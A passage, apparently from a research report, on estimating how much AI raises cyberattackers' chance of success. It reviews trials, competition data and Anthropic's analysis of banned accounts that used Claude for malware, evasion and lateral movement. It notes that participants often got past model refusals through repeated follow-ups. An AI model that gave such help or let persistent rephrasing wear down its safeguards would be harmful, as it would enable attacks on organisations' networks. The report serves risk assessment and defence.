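But ratios are unreliable when the baseline is tiny. Nobody can measure whether a novice's chance of moving through a network is 0.05 or 0.01. If it is 0.01, the novice's baseline falls to 0.000009 and the ratio rises from 360 to 1,800, although the chance with AI is still 0.0162. The difference stays at about 0.016. If the baseline is zero, the ratio is undefined. A similar problem arises with the number of attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* gives the example of unskilled hackers targeting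 a uranium processing plant, where the number of attackers and the number of attempts could both be zero before AI.

Ratios also have a ceiling for capable attackers. The state already succeeds 65.8% of the time, so even a perfect AI could multiply its chance of success by only 1.5, though that would be a rise of 34 percentage points. An assessor who reported only ratios would conclude that AI matters little to states, however capable the AI was.

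The difference is the better measure of marginal risk, because multiplying it by the number of attempts gives the expected number of extra successes. Anterola and colleagues also use a difference to estimate harm. They multiply the number of attacks, the chance of success and the harm from each success, with and without AI, and subtract the second product from the first. The ratio is more useful for finding which gap the AI has closed.

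Safety policies often leave this choice open. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticises a policy whose thresholds depend on "material uplift". The developer proposes to measure uplift with trials that compare people with and without the model, but doesn't define how much is material. In the worked example, an assessor using ratios could call the novice's 360-fold gain material and the group's 1.7-fold gain immaterial, while one using differences could conclude the opposite.

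### Choosing a combination rule

Taking the better of the two assumes that, in each phase, either the attacker or the AI does the work. An attacker who can use both has another option, which is to let each try and count the phase as passed if either succeeds. If their attempts are independent, the phase fails only when both fail:

c = 1 − (1 − b) × (1 − q)

Under this *either-succeeds* rule, all three attackers do better.

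| Attacker | Without AI | Better of the two | Either succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.000045 | 0.0162 | 0.034 |
| Criminal group | 0.087 | 0.146 | 0.302 |
| State operator | 0.658 | 0.658 | 0.793 |

The state now gains 13 percentage points, although it is better than the AI in every phase. Its experts fail to produce an exploit 10% of the time, and the AI succeeds in half of those cases. Measured as a difference in percentage points, the state now gains more than the novice. The conclusion that a capable state gets nothing from this AI therefore came from the combination rule, not the scores.

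The right rule depends on whether the attacker gets a second try. Exploit development allows one because the attacker can work on a private copy of the target's software, where a failed exploit alerts nobody. If the state's experts fail, they can hand the problem to the AI and lose little by doing so. The either-succeeds rule is therefore reasonable for this phase.

An attacker usually gets only one try at evasion, because once defenders have noticed the intrusion, it is too late to try the AI's method instead. Murray and colleagues use a CHOICE gate for cases like this, in which taking one option rules out the others. Their example is an attacker who has picked one way of removing data and can't switch to another because of the risk of exposure. In these cases, an assessor should use the better of the attacker's own method and the AI's, provided the attacker can tell which is better.

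A realistic calculation can use different rules for different phases. If the either-succeeds rule applies to exploit development and the better-of-two rule to every other phase, the novice reaches 0.017, the group 0.190 and the state 0.694. The novice's result is close to what the better-of-two rule gives for all phases, because a novice's own attempt at an exploit adds almost nothing to the AI's. The group and the state gain noticeably more from the change.

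Even when a phase allows a second try, the attempts may not be independent, because people and AI systems tend to fail on the same hard problems. If the AI can solve only problems that the state's experts can also solve, the joint chance of success is the experts' own, which is the better of the two. The two rules therefore give a range for these phases, from the better of the two chances when one side can solve everything the other can, to the either-succeeds result when the attempts are independent. The joint chance could exceed the either-succeeds result if the attacker and the AI were good at opposite things.

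Real teams often do worse than the better-of-two rule assumes, even though the rule looks cautious. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 420 papers about people working with generative AI, which were not selected for any connection with hacking. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35 standard deviations.

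These averages can't go directly into the formula because they aren't probabilities and results varied widely between experiments. The comparison with the better of the two uses only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects. AI agents searched for and extracted the data, and the researchers checked small samples by hand. But an earlier meta-analysis by the same team, mostly of older kinds of AI, found the same pattern.

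A likely explanation is that people don't know when to trust the AI. If the state in the worked example mistakenly handed evasion to the AI, its chance of success in that phase would drop from 0.9 to 0.2. Its chance of completing the attack would drop from 0.658 to 0.146, which is no better than the criminal group's chance with AI. Neither combination rule accounts for such mistakes, so an assessor who expects them needs a lower value of *c*.

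Splitting the work may reduce the problem. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, as they would if an attacker gave the AI only certain phases. The finding is exploratory and doesn't establish cause. The earlier evidence was thin, since only four effects in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), about 1% of the total, came from experiments that set the division of labour in advance. Researchers have therefore barely tested the situation that the better-of-two rule describes.

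### The effect of the next improvement

We can use the same framework to predict whom a future AI system would help. Starting from the better-of-two results, raising any one of the AI's scores to 0.9 does not affect the state, because the state is already at 0.9 or above in every phase.

| AI score raised to 0.9 | Novice's new chance | Criminal group's new chance |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit development (from 0.5) | 0.029 (1.8 times) | 0.262 (1.8 times) |
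| Movement inside the network (from 0.3) | 0.049 (3 times) | 0.219 (1.5 times) |
| Evasion (from 0.2) | 0.073 (4.5 times) | 0.219 (1.5 times) |
| Theft or extortion (from 0.6) | 0.024 (1.5 times) | 0.146 (no change) |

Once they have the AI, the novice benefits most from better evasion and the group from better exploits, because these are their bottlenecks. Before AI, the novice scored lower on exploit development and movement than on evasion, but the AI helped so much with those two that evasion became the weakest phase. An assessor who identifies bottlenecks only from the baseline would miss this change.

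Ratios and differences again rank the attackers' gains differently. Better evasion multiplies the novice's chance of completing an attack by 4.5 and the group's by only 1.5, but it adds 7.3 percentage points to the group's chance and 5.7 to the novice's. The group is good at all the other phases, so an improvement in one phase leads to more completed attacks.

AI systems improve unevenly in practice. Anterola and colleagues cite an analysis that put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in exploit development, with a less clear lead in finding software flaws. In the worked example, progress concentrated in exploit development would mainly worry defenders against criminal groups. A developer that tracked only exploit scores could miss improvements in evasion, which would matter most to novices.

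### How much of the AI's ability can the attacker use?

So far, *q* has been the AI's test score, which assumes that every attacker can get the same performance from the AI as the testers did. The *usable share*, *s*, is the fraction of that performance a given attacker can get in practice. The assessor replaces *q* with *s* × *q* before applying the combination rule.

The share can be below 1 for several reasons. The system may refuse requests that look malicious. The attacker may not know what to ask for, or may not notice wrong answers. Evaluators may also have better supporting software or spend more on computing. Anterola and colleagues report gains of up to 59% on the 32-step network when testers let models process 100 million tokens (small pieces of text) instead of 10 million, with no sign of levelling off. A test with a large computing budget therefore overstates what a novice with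 little money could get from the same system.

Suppose the usable share is one half in every phase. The AI's effective scores fall to 0.45, 0.25, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.3. The novice does better alone in reconnaissance and delivery, and the AI only matches the novice at evasion and at theft or extortion. The chance of completing the attack falls from 0.0162 to 0.000675, and the gain falls from 360 times to 15 times. Halving the share cuts the gain by a factor of 24 because the losses multiply across phases.

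A criminal group that can use the same share of the AI's ability gains nothing. Its own chance of success in exploit development is 0.3, so it benefits only if it can use more than 60% of the AI's ability there. Skilled attackers may well be able to use a larger share than novices, since they know what to ask and can check the answers. If so, assuming the same share for both overstates the gap between their gains.

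The gain also depends on whether the attacker loses some of the AI's help in each phase or all of it at once. A different novice might have a 50% chance of getting around the system's safeguards, after which the system helps fully in every phase. That novice succeeds 0.8% of the time on average, a gain of about 180 times. Both novices seem to get "half the AI's ability", but the second novice's gain is twelve times as large. Losing all the help at once is typical of a system whose safeguards either hold or fail completely, whereas lack of skill is more likely to reduce performance in every phase.

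*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* assumes that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities, on the grounds that determined people can currently get around most safeguards. It suggests adding a single factor for the chance of getting access as safeguards improve. That factor would account for safeguards that either hold or fail completely, but not for attackers who have full access and use it badly. Accounting for those attackers requires an estimate, ideally based on measurements, of the share of the AI's abilities they can use in each phase of an attack.

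### Doing more attacks with the same staff

An AI system can help an attacker without making each operation more likely to succeed. Under the better-of-two rule, the state's chance of success stayed at 0.658. If it has enough staff for 20 operations a year, it should expect about 13.2 successes. If the AI halves the labour each operation takes, the same staff can run 40 operations, which doubles the expected successes to about 26.3 even though efficacy uplift is zero.

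Labour saving is therefore a form of volume uplift. The assessor computes it separately and then multiplies:

Expected successes = number of attempts × chance of success

When AI both raises an attacker's chance of success and reduces the labour per attack, the two ratios multiply. A criminal group that runs 100 attacks a year would expect 8.7 successes without AI. Better exploits raise that to 14.6, and halving the labour lets the group run twice as many attacks, for 29.2 successes, or 3.3 times the original number. Saving labour alone does little for a novice, because almost none of the extra attacks would succeed.

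Halving the labour for a whole operation is harder than halving it for one phase. In the Google survey described earlier, experts estimated that weaponization took 36% of an attack's resources on average. If those resources were all labour and AI halved the labour for weaponization alone, the total would fall by 18%, and the same staff could run about 1.2 times as many attacks. Even if AI did all the weaponization without any staff time, they could run only about 1.6 times as many. The same calculation works for a state, though its figures would differ.

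Rodriguez and colleagues think falling costs are the main danger from AI in cyberattacks. They propose measuring how long the AI takes compared with a person using ordinary tools, how often it succeeds, how much expertise its user needs and how easily it can repeat the task on other targets. Murray and colleagues prefer probabilities, because measuring cost requires converting time, money and knowledge into one unit. But they accept that cost may be a simpler way to define uplift. For a state that already succeeds at most things, measuring cost would reveal a change that measuring the chance of success can't.

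Saved labour may not lead to more successes, because an attacker also needs servers and worthwhile targets, and more attacks draw more police attention. The state may run out of easy targets and move on to better-defended ones, which would lower its chance of success per operation. It may also reuse the same tools more often, giving defenders more chances to learn to recognise them. Expected successes therefore double from 13.2 to 26.3 only if labour is the sole limit and the extra operations are like the old ones. The state could instead keep to 20 operations and use the saved time to prepare each one better, and some of the benefit would then appear as efficacy uplift.

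### Test scores are not probabilities of success

The most serious objection to the calculation is that nobody knows the real values of *q*. A score of 0.5 in exploit development means the AI solved half the challenges in a test. It could still fail to produce a working exploit against more than half the companies an attacker might choose, because their defences may be much stronger.

Tests of whole attacks reduce this problem but don't remove it. Anterola and colleagues describe the 32-step network as the best public proxy for this kind of ability, but say it doesn't directly estimate success in real cybercrime. For example, every attempt enters the network the same way. The samples are also small. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate of about 3% to 56%, even on that one network.

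The baselines are just as uncertain, because records of real attacks rarely show how often a particular kind of attacker completes a given phase. Risk modellers therefore ask experts to estimate both the baseline and the effect of an AI model with a given test score.

Murray and colleagues ran a small check on whether such experts pay attention. They gave one reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had secretly falsified along with the reasoning behind them, and he objected to all three. This suggests that he was paying attention, but he could have spotted badly wrong numbers without being able to confirm that the others were right.

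Proper calibration would begin with trials in which people of known skill attack realistic, defended networks, some with the AI and some without. Researchers would record success in each phase and in the whole attack. The phase results would show where uplift comes from, and the overall result would show whether multiplying the phase results gives the right answer. Researchers would need to repeat the trials against weaker and stronger defences. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* considers such controlled studies ideal, but notes that they are expensive and that nobody can run a realistic one with elite state operators. It also notes that trials measure only existing systems, while expert estimates can cover future ones.

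Records of real attacks provide another check. If a risk model predicts ten times as much damage but consistent yearly figures show no change, Murray and colleagues would count that as significant evidence against the model. It wouldn't show which number was wrong, because the AI might be less useful than its scores suggest, or defenders might have improved at the same time.

Errors in the AI's scores matter more for attackers who rely on more of its abilities. Suppose the true values of all five AI scores in the worked example are 20% lower. The novice relies on all five, so the errors compound and the estimate of 0.0162 is about three times the true value. The criminal group relies on the AI only for exploits, so its estimate of 0.146 is 25% too high. The novice's estimate therefore needs good evidence about all five abilities, while the group's needs good evidence about the AI's exploit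 ability and the group's own skills.

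## Do novices gain more from AI than skilled people when both are tested?

When researchers have tested both groups, AI has usually helped novices complete tasks more than it has helped skilled people. The evidence is weak because most studies were small and chance could explain many of the differences. Skilled people may gain more in speed, but the main evidence for that comes from a competition in which teams chose whether to use AI.

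A trial measures the gain from AI directly, so nobody has to guess a combination rule or a usable share.

### RAND's randomised trial

The best-designed test so far is a trial that RAND ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and published in May 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, commissioned it to measure how much AI helps attackers below expert level.

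The trial compared participants in different skill tiers, including novices and "technical participants". Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, describe the technical participants as fairly advanced technical users, some with a background in cybersecurity, so this tier was not a group of professional attackers.

The trial randomly gave AI tools to half of its 157 participants. The two halves should have been similar in skill and motivation, so a large difference in results would probably be due to the AI.

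The challenges covered network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. They included three attack chains, each a series of questions that led participants through a complete attack. Participants had eight hours. They used the AI models as chatbots, which could explain things and write code, but participants had to carry out the attacks themselves. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

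On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 for technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. The estimates for completing whole chains were generally not statistically significant, and RAND says it has limited evidence that novices gain more.

By a rough calculation, 157 people are too few to settle the question. If half of them were novices, about 39 novices had AI and 39 didn't. If about 30% of novices would finish the chain with or without AI, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to 20 percentage points in either direction, more than the 18 points in the trial.

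The gains of novices and technical people differ by 13 points, but the margin of error on that difference would be almost 30 points because it combines the errors from both tiers. RAND's result is therefore compatible with novices gaining much more than technical people, or no more than them. A trial would need roughly 1,500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a 13-point difference.

Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, while technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. Neither speedup was statistically significant. AI may also have changed who finished. If it helped some slow novices finish who would otherwise have given up, their times would make the AI group look slower, and the true speedup for novices would be greater than 2.2 times.

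The models' safeguards hindered participants but often didn't stop them. Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured how much the models helped with their safeguards on, and an attacker with an unrestricted model of the same ability might have gained more.

### Onboarding and execution

Novices gained most on the first questions of the attack chains. RAND calls this *onboarding* uplift, meaning that AI gave people some combination of basic skills and motivation to continue, and distinguishes it from *execution* uplift, a boost across all the tasks in a chain.

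The distinction matters because execution uplift, unlike onboarding uplift, compounds over a long attack. Suppose a novice has a 50% chance of getting through each of five steps, and so a 3.1% chance of finishing. If AI raises the chance for only the first step to 90%, the chance of finishing rises to 5.6%, or 1.8 times the original. If AI raises the chance for every step to 60%, the chance of finishing rises to 7.8%, or 2.5 times the original. With ten such steps, onboarding uplift still multiplies the chance of finishing by 1.8, but execution uplift multiplies it by 6.2.

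Onboarding also changes who reaches the later phases. In a hypothetical group of 100 novices without AI, 40 get through the first phase and 20 finish the attack. With AI, 70 get through the first phase, but the extra 30 are weaker and only 3 of them finish, so the number who finish rises from 20 to 23.

Among the people who got through the first phase, half of those without AI went on to finish, compared with a third of those with it. An assessor could misread this as evidence that AI made people worse at the later phases, when in fact it harmed nobody. Randomisation makes the two groups comparable at the start of a trial, but it doesn't keep them comparable once some people have failed the first phase.

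The opposite mistake is to raise the first phase's success rate to 70% in a risk model and leave the rate for the rest of the attack at 50%. The model would then predict that 35 people finish, when only 23 do. The model also has to lower the average success rate in every later phase, because closing an early gap lets more weak attackers reach those phases.

Motivation is hard to place in a phase-by-phase model because it isn't a skill that belongs to any phase. If AI keeps people from giving up, part of its effect is volume uplift, because they make more attempts. RAND advises companies' security teams to prepare for more persistent attackers, and advises AI developers to avoid enabling new would-be attackers. AI's effect on persistence is hard to estimate outside a trial. Volunteers on a practice exercise may give up sooner than a criminal who expects to be paid, so encouragement may help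 the volunteers more.

It is also unclear whether onboarding uplift means uplift in the early phases of an intrusion. The first questions in a chain may also be the easiest, and AI may simply be good at easy questions. Researchers could separate these explanations by starting some participants halfway through an attack, with the earlier phases already done. If those participants gained most from AI on their first task, whichever phase it came from, AI's main contribution would be to get people started.

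A much smaller study suggests that AI helps by getting people started. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed someone with no experience of penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses) who learned capture-the-flag challenges with an AI agent. It attributes the benefit to "structured orientation", help with finding a way through unfamiliar tools and tasks. The study compared this novice with people who had attempted a national competition, not with a similar beginner who had no AI, so it can suggest how AI helps but can't measure how much.

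### Smaller studies

An older study found the same pattern as RAND, and its result was equally uncertain. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) tested Meta's Llama 3 405B with 62 volunteers from the company's staff. Half were experts in offensive security and half had technical jobs outside security. Each spent an hour on one hacking challenge without the model, then an hour on another of similar difficulty with it.

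With AI, the non-experts completed 22% more phases and saved about nine minutes per phase, while the experts completed 6% fewer and saved less than two minutes. None of these differences was statistically significant, and no non-expert finished either challenge.

The 22% is hard to interpret because everybody worked without AI first and could apply what they had learned to the second challenge. Beginners probably learn more from an hour's practice than experts do, so practice alone could have produced some or all of the novices' gain. Other problems biased the results against AI. Some participants were short of time in the second session, and some waited for the model to finish long answers so that the researchers would have the complete output.

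Wan and colleagues also noticed that the phases AI sped up for novices wouldn't have taken them much longer without it. This fits RAND's finding about the first questions, and it suggests that an assessor shouldn't assume AI has closed a gap whenever novices finish a phase faster.

The clearest difference between novices and experts comes from a study of reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. Attackers do this to find flaws they can exploit. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) gave 24 novices and 24 experts two programs to analyse, and switched on AI features for one of the two at random. Participants then explained in writing how to get at a secret that the program protected. Two researchers scored each explanation from 0 to 8 and agreed on 98% of the points.

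The main measure was points per minute. With AI, the novices' rate rose from about 0.04 to 0.07, a 98% increase before rounding, and did not differ significantly from the experts' rate. The experts' rate rose only slightly, and not significantly. The AI was best at recognising standard algorithms. It also reported things that weren't there and misled some experts about where the flaws were.

This is good evidence that AI can help less experienced people understand code faster. It is weaker evidence about how their gain compares with the experts', because a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other doesn't prove that the groups differ. The participants could read the code but not run it, which ruled out some of the experts' usual methods. The "novices" had worked on reverse engineering for two years on average, against six for the experts. Basque and colleagues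 also mainly recruited people who already used AI for this work, whereas a true beginner might not know which of its answers to trust.

*Script Kiddie Uplift*, a paper by Che, Poveda and colleagues at a 2026 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR, studied only novices. ("Script kiddie" is slang for an attacker who relies on code written by others.) The 38 participants made 101 attempts at eight tasks. Participants with AI-written code got 0.88 steps further on average than participants with only the internet (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71), and they did better on seven of the eight tasks.

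When Che and colleagues analysed the results task by task instead, they estimated a 59% chance that a participant with the code would do better than one without it. The confidence interval ran from 46% to 72%, which includes 50%, meaning no effect. They think eight tasks were probably too few for this test.

Weaker novices gained the most from AI. Among people who did tasks both with and without it, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. Some of this may be regression to the mean, since people who do badly once are often partly unlucky and tend to do better next time. The study had no skilled group, so it can't show whether the trend continues beyond novices.

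### The Hack The Box competition

In March 2026, news reports drew what looks like the opposite conclusion from a much larger set of data. A typical headline was IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026). The data came from NeuroGrid, a three-day online competition with 36 challenges, held in November 2025. Hack The Box, a company that sells cybersecurity training, organised the competition and compared 120 teams that used AI agents under human oversight with 958 human-only teams.

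The original report, Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, supports only half of that headline. AI-assisted teams' advantage in solving challenges was largest when all teams were compared and smaller among the best teams, while their advantage in speed was larger among higher-ranked teams.

| Teams compared | Solve rate of AI-assisted teams relative to human-only teams | Speed of AI-assisted teams relative to human-only teams |
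|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Top 25% | 2.84 times | 1.4 to 1.7 times |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 2.9 times |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times | 4.1 times |

The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI-assisted team solved 32. There were three challenges that no AI-assisted team solved. These results agree with the trials in one respect, which is that AI made less difference to what already skilled people could solve.

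The elite teams solved 1.69 times as many challenges, and they solved those challenges 4.1 times faster. The company's press release mistakenly describes the 4.1 figure as "more output for elite teams", and IT Brief New Zealand repeated this.

The claim that AI "hinders rookies" rests on a figure from Hack The Box in the same press release: lower-performing AI-assisted teams were 12.5% slower than their human-only counterparts and often got stuck in unproductive loops. The claim may be right, but the comparison is flawed because a team has a solving time only if it solves the challenge. A weak team that succeeds because of AI adds a slow time to the AI group, while a similar team without AI fails and adds nothing to the human-only group. As a result, AI could appear to slow the weakest teams even if it made every team faster.

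Even the average speed is in dispute. Hack The Box says that, among all teams that solved anything, those using AI were 43% faster. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, a news report on the same competition, says the AI-assisted teams were marginally slower on average. Hack The Box used medians, which are little affected by a few very long times, and the results might differ because the news report used another kind of average.

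The bigger problem is that teams chose for themselves whether to use AI. A team that sets up an AI agent for a competition is probably more committed than a typical entrant, and may be more skilled. More than half of the 958 human-only teams solved nothing, which suggests many entered casually. Some of the 3.2-fold advantage must come from differences like these, but the data can't show how much.

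Another difficulty is that the "top 5%" are the teams that did best in the competition, including any help from AI, rather than the teams that were most skilled beforehand. A mediocre team with an excellent agent could count as elite. If Hack The Box took the top 5% of each group separately, the elite AI-assisted group was six teams. The company also uses rank as a stand-in for career stage, so its advice about junior and mid-career staff isn't based on how much experience anyone actually had.

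Hard challenges can also distort the company's comparison of solve rates, because few teams solve them. For each challenge, the company divided the share of AI-assisted teams that succeeded by the share of human-only teams that did, then averaged these ratios. If five teams from each group solve a challenge, that is 4.2% of the AI-assisted teams and 0.5% of the human-only teams, a ratio of about 8 based on only ten teams.

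The result here also depends on whether we compare ratios or differences. AI-assisted teams solved 42.6% of the very easy challenges, against 19.1% for human-only teams, and 20.1% of the easy ones, against 5.9%. The advantage is larger on the very easy challenges as a difference (24 percentage points against 14) but larger on the easy ones as a ratio (3.4 against 2.2). Hack The Box reports that AI's advantage, measured as a ratio, peaked at 3.89 on medium challenges.

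The data still have some value, because over a thousand teams took part and a fourfold difference in speed is large. But Hack The Box has a commercial interest in concluding that companies still need to train their people, and a competition can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of who uses it.

Hack The Box acknowledges this problem in *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*, a later report on a different competition. Accounts registered as AI agents appear in 17 of the top 25 teams of 2026, but the company cautions that this doesn't prove the agents caused the better results, since strong teams may have been quicker to adopt them.

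### Why the results differ

Task difficulty could explain much of the disagreement, because a test can only show a gain if people have room to improve. Suppose AI triples everyone's odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure).

| Task | Novice without AI | Novice with AI | Expert without AI | Expert with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40% | 67% | 90% | 96% |
| Hard | 1% | 3% | 40% | 67% |

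AI helps both people equally by this measure, but their gains in percentage points depend on the task. On the easy task, the novice gains 27 points and the expert 6. On the hard task, the novice gains 2 and the expert 27. This is because the expert has little room to improve on the easy task, and the novice still nearly always fails the hard one.

RAND's results could follow the same pattern. If most technical participants could finish the easiest chain without help, they had little room to improve, and the novices' gain of 18 points against their 5 would not show that AI is more useful to novices. On the harder chains, almost everyone scored at the bottom of the scale, so those results provide little evidence about either group. The reverse-engineering study is less open to this objection because, without AI, its experts averaged 4.79 points out of 8 and its novices 3.12, which left both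 groups plenty of room to improve.

An assessor therefore can't assume that because novices gain more on an easy test, they will also gain more against a hard target. The same AI system may mostly help more novices succeed against a business with weak defences, but mostly help more professionals succeed against a well-defended one.

The studies also used the word "novice" for quite different people and gave them different kinds of AI.

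| Study | Less skilled group | More skilled group | Form of AI | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Novices | Technical people, mostly below expert level | Chatbots | 8 hours |
| Wan and colleagues | Technical staff outside security | Offensive security experts | Chatbot | 1 hour per challenge |
| Basque and colleagues | People with about 2 years' experience | People with about 6 years' experience | Assistant inside an analysis program | About 70 minutes per challenge |
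| Hack The Box | Lower-ranked teams | Top-ranked teams | Agents with human oversight | 3 days |

Some of Meta's "novices" might have counted as technical participants in RAND's trial. If AI helps people with a little technical knowledge more than it helps complete beginners or experts, studies that define "novice" differently will get different results even if all of them are right.

Whether the AI is a chatbot or an agent probably matters more. A chatbot's user has to ask the right question, run the code and work out why it failed, and a complete beginner may fail at any of these. An agent does most of that itself, so a weak user may get further with it. A strong user can run several agents at once and quickly notice when one is going wrong, which might explain why the best teams in the competition were so much faster.

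RAND's finding that chatbot users couldn't finish the harder chains no longer describes what a novice can do with current AI. Sperisen and colleagues found that agents available in April 2026 solved the same challenges in under an hour each. The trial is still a useful measure of what people gained from chatbots in 2025, and its method would work equally well for agents.

Newer research has moved towards testing AI systems without people. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026), for example, compares autonomous agents with existing data from Basque and colleagues' participants, who analysed the same programs. This comparison shows what an agent can do alone, but not how much it would help a novice or an expert.

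### Attackers and phases that no trial covers

No published trial appears to have tested a criminal group or a state operator. RAND deliberately studied people below expert level. The closest stand-ins for skilled attackers are the roughly 31 security experts at Meta. But each worked alone for an hour with a model from 2024, without the suppliers a criminal group has or the time a state has.

The experts' small gains in these trials are poor evidence that AI does little for states or criminals. The trials mostly measured whether people could complete a task and how quickly, but a state would benefit mainly by getting more work done. The competition's speed figures are slight evidence of such a gain, but its challenges lasted only a few hours, so it's unclear whether the gain would hold for a whole operation.

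Professional red teams, which companies hire to attack their own networks, would be better stand-ins, especially if researchers recorded how many hours of work each operation took with and without AI.

Existing trials also provide little evidence about evasion. RAND's challenges used passive systems, so Sperisen and colleagues recommend that future tests include defenders who can detect and respond to an attack.

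## Which parts of an attack do real attackers hand to AI?

Real attackers mostly use AI to write and disguise malware, usually before an attack begins. Far fewer use it to move around inside a victim's network, though this use appears to be growing. Most of the evidence comes from AI companies, which can see what people ask their systems to do but often not what happens to the victims.

These records complement the trials because the attackers chose what to ask AI to do. If the descriptions of attackers' gaps are right, we would expect attackers to use AI in the phases they can't manage alone or lack the staff for.

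### What 832 banned accounts used AI for

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned from its AI model, Claude, for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done, picked out the attack methods and matched them to ATT&CK. This gave 13,873 observations, covering all 14 tactics that ATT&CK had at the time.

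| What the account used Claude for | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Evasion of any kind | 84% |
| Developing capabilities, mostly malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 65% |
| Collecting data from a victim's computer | 56% |
| Disabling or bypassing security tools | 55% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

The high share for developing capabilities fits the idea that novices and some criminals can't write good malware themselves. But these shares don't directly measure gaps in attackers' skills, because attackers might not use AI for a phase they are bad at if the AI is bad at it too or if they never get that far.

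For example, only 54 accounts (6.5%) used Claude for lateral movement, which could mean that AI is weak at this phase, that few attackers broke in, or both. The low share is consistent with the first explanation, and the NCSC forecast in 2024 that AI would have little or no role in this phase. However, attackers need help moving through a network only once they are inside one, and the fraction of accounts whose users got that far is unknown. If it was a tenth, the 54 accounts would be 65% of that group.

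The 84% share for evasion is also weak evidence that AI helps novices stay unnoticed once they are inside a network, because much of this activity consisted of making malicious code harder for security software to recognise.

Attackers' use of AI shifted slightly towards later phases of an attack between the first and second halves of the year. Account discovery (finding which user accounts exist in a network) rose by 8.9% and automated exfiltration by 6.2%, while capability development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. The most common techniques stayed much the same, though, and the median account used Claude for 16 techniques in both halves.

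### A score that adds instead of multiplying

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which is the sum of three parts:

- **Threat (up to 35 points)** covers how clear the user's malicious intent is, their technical sophistication, any intelligence about them and their efforts to avoid detection.
- **Vulnerability (up to 35 points)** usually refers to a victim's weaknesses, but here it means how far the model could enable the requested harm and how risky the interface is. Interfaces that can automate actions get more points.
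- **Impact (up to 30 points)** covers the actual or potential consequences of the AI's involvement.

Traditional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero in any of them makes the risk zero. Guru and colleagues add them instead so that the score still works when one part is missing or unclear. Their examples include a user who deliberately builds working malware but has no known victim, and an inexperienced user who accidentally produces an exploit that can spread by itself. Multiplication would score both at zero, although a security team would want to know about them.

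An account with 30 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and none for impact would score 60, the same as an account with 20 for each. If we instead multiplied the three parts, each as a fraction of its maximum, the first account would score 0 and the second about 0.22.

The additive score ranks cases by how much attention they deserve. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't estimate the chance that an attack succeeds. An account that scores 80 isn't twice as likely to succeed as one that scores 40, so a risk model that multiplies probabilities across the phases of an attack can't use the score in their place.

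The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. If the halves had similar numbers of accounts, chance would rarely produce a difference above about 7 percentage points, so the rise of nearly 23 points is probably real within this set of accounts.

The cause is less certain. Guru and colleagues think attackers are using AI for riskier work, but accept that better detection may have contributed. The models may also have improved. Because the score includes points for what the model can enable, a more capable model could raise an account's score even if the user's requests stayed the same.

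The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Guru and colleagues call this the strongest marker of a high-risk attacker. But part of the link may come from how the score is calculated, because an intrusion already under way gets more points for impact than malware that nobody has used.

### Does the attacker's skill predict the score?

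Technical sophistication is only weakly related to the rest of the score. Guru and colleagues removed sophistication from the total to avoid correlating it with itself. Its correlation with what remained was 0.28, so differences in sophistication account for about 8% of the variation in the other points. Removing sophistication also left the six highest-scoring accounts in the same order.

They conclude that an attacker's skill is a weak predictor of how much uplift AI might provide. The result doesn't support that conclusion, because the score doesn't account for what the attacker could have done without AI. Suppose an expert and a beginner each use Claude to write the same malware. The expert could have written it alone in a week, while the beginner could never have written it alone. The beginner gained far more, but both could get the same points for the model's contribution and for impact.

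A weak correlation could mean that novices gain more than experts, because if AI brings everyone to about the same level, those who started lowest have gained the most. But the score doesn't measure the level each person reached, so it can't show whether this happened.

The measure of skill is also uncertain. A Claude model graded each user's sophistication from their prompts and tool use, considering factors such as the expertise required and whether the tools were custom-made. This method may underrate an expert who types short, careless instructions and overrate a beginner who copies an expert's prompts or whose AI agent chooses the tools.

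Random errors in the grades would make the correlation look weaker than it is. If half of the variation in the grades were random error, the correlation with true skill would be about 0.40 instead of 0.28. But if the model gave higher grades to people who asked for more harmful things, that bias would inflate the correlation.

The choice of accounts could also weaken the correlation. Anthropic might notice an account because its user is clearly skilled or because the requests are clearly harmful. Accounts with neither trait would tend to be missing, which would make skill and risk look less related than they are among everyone who misuses AI.

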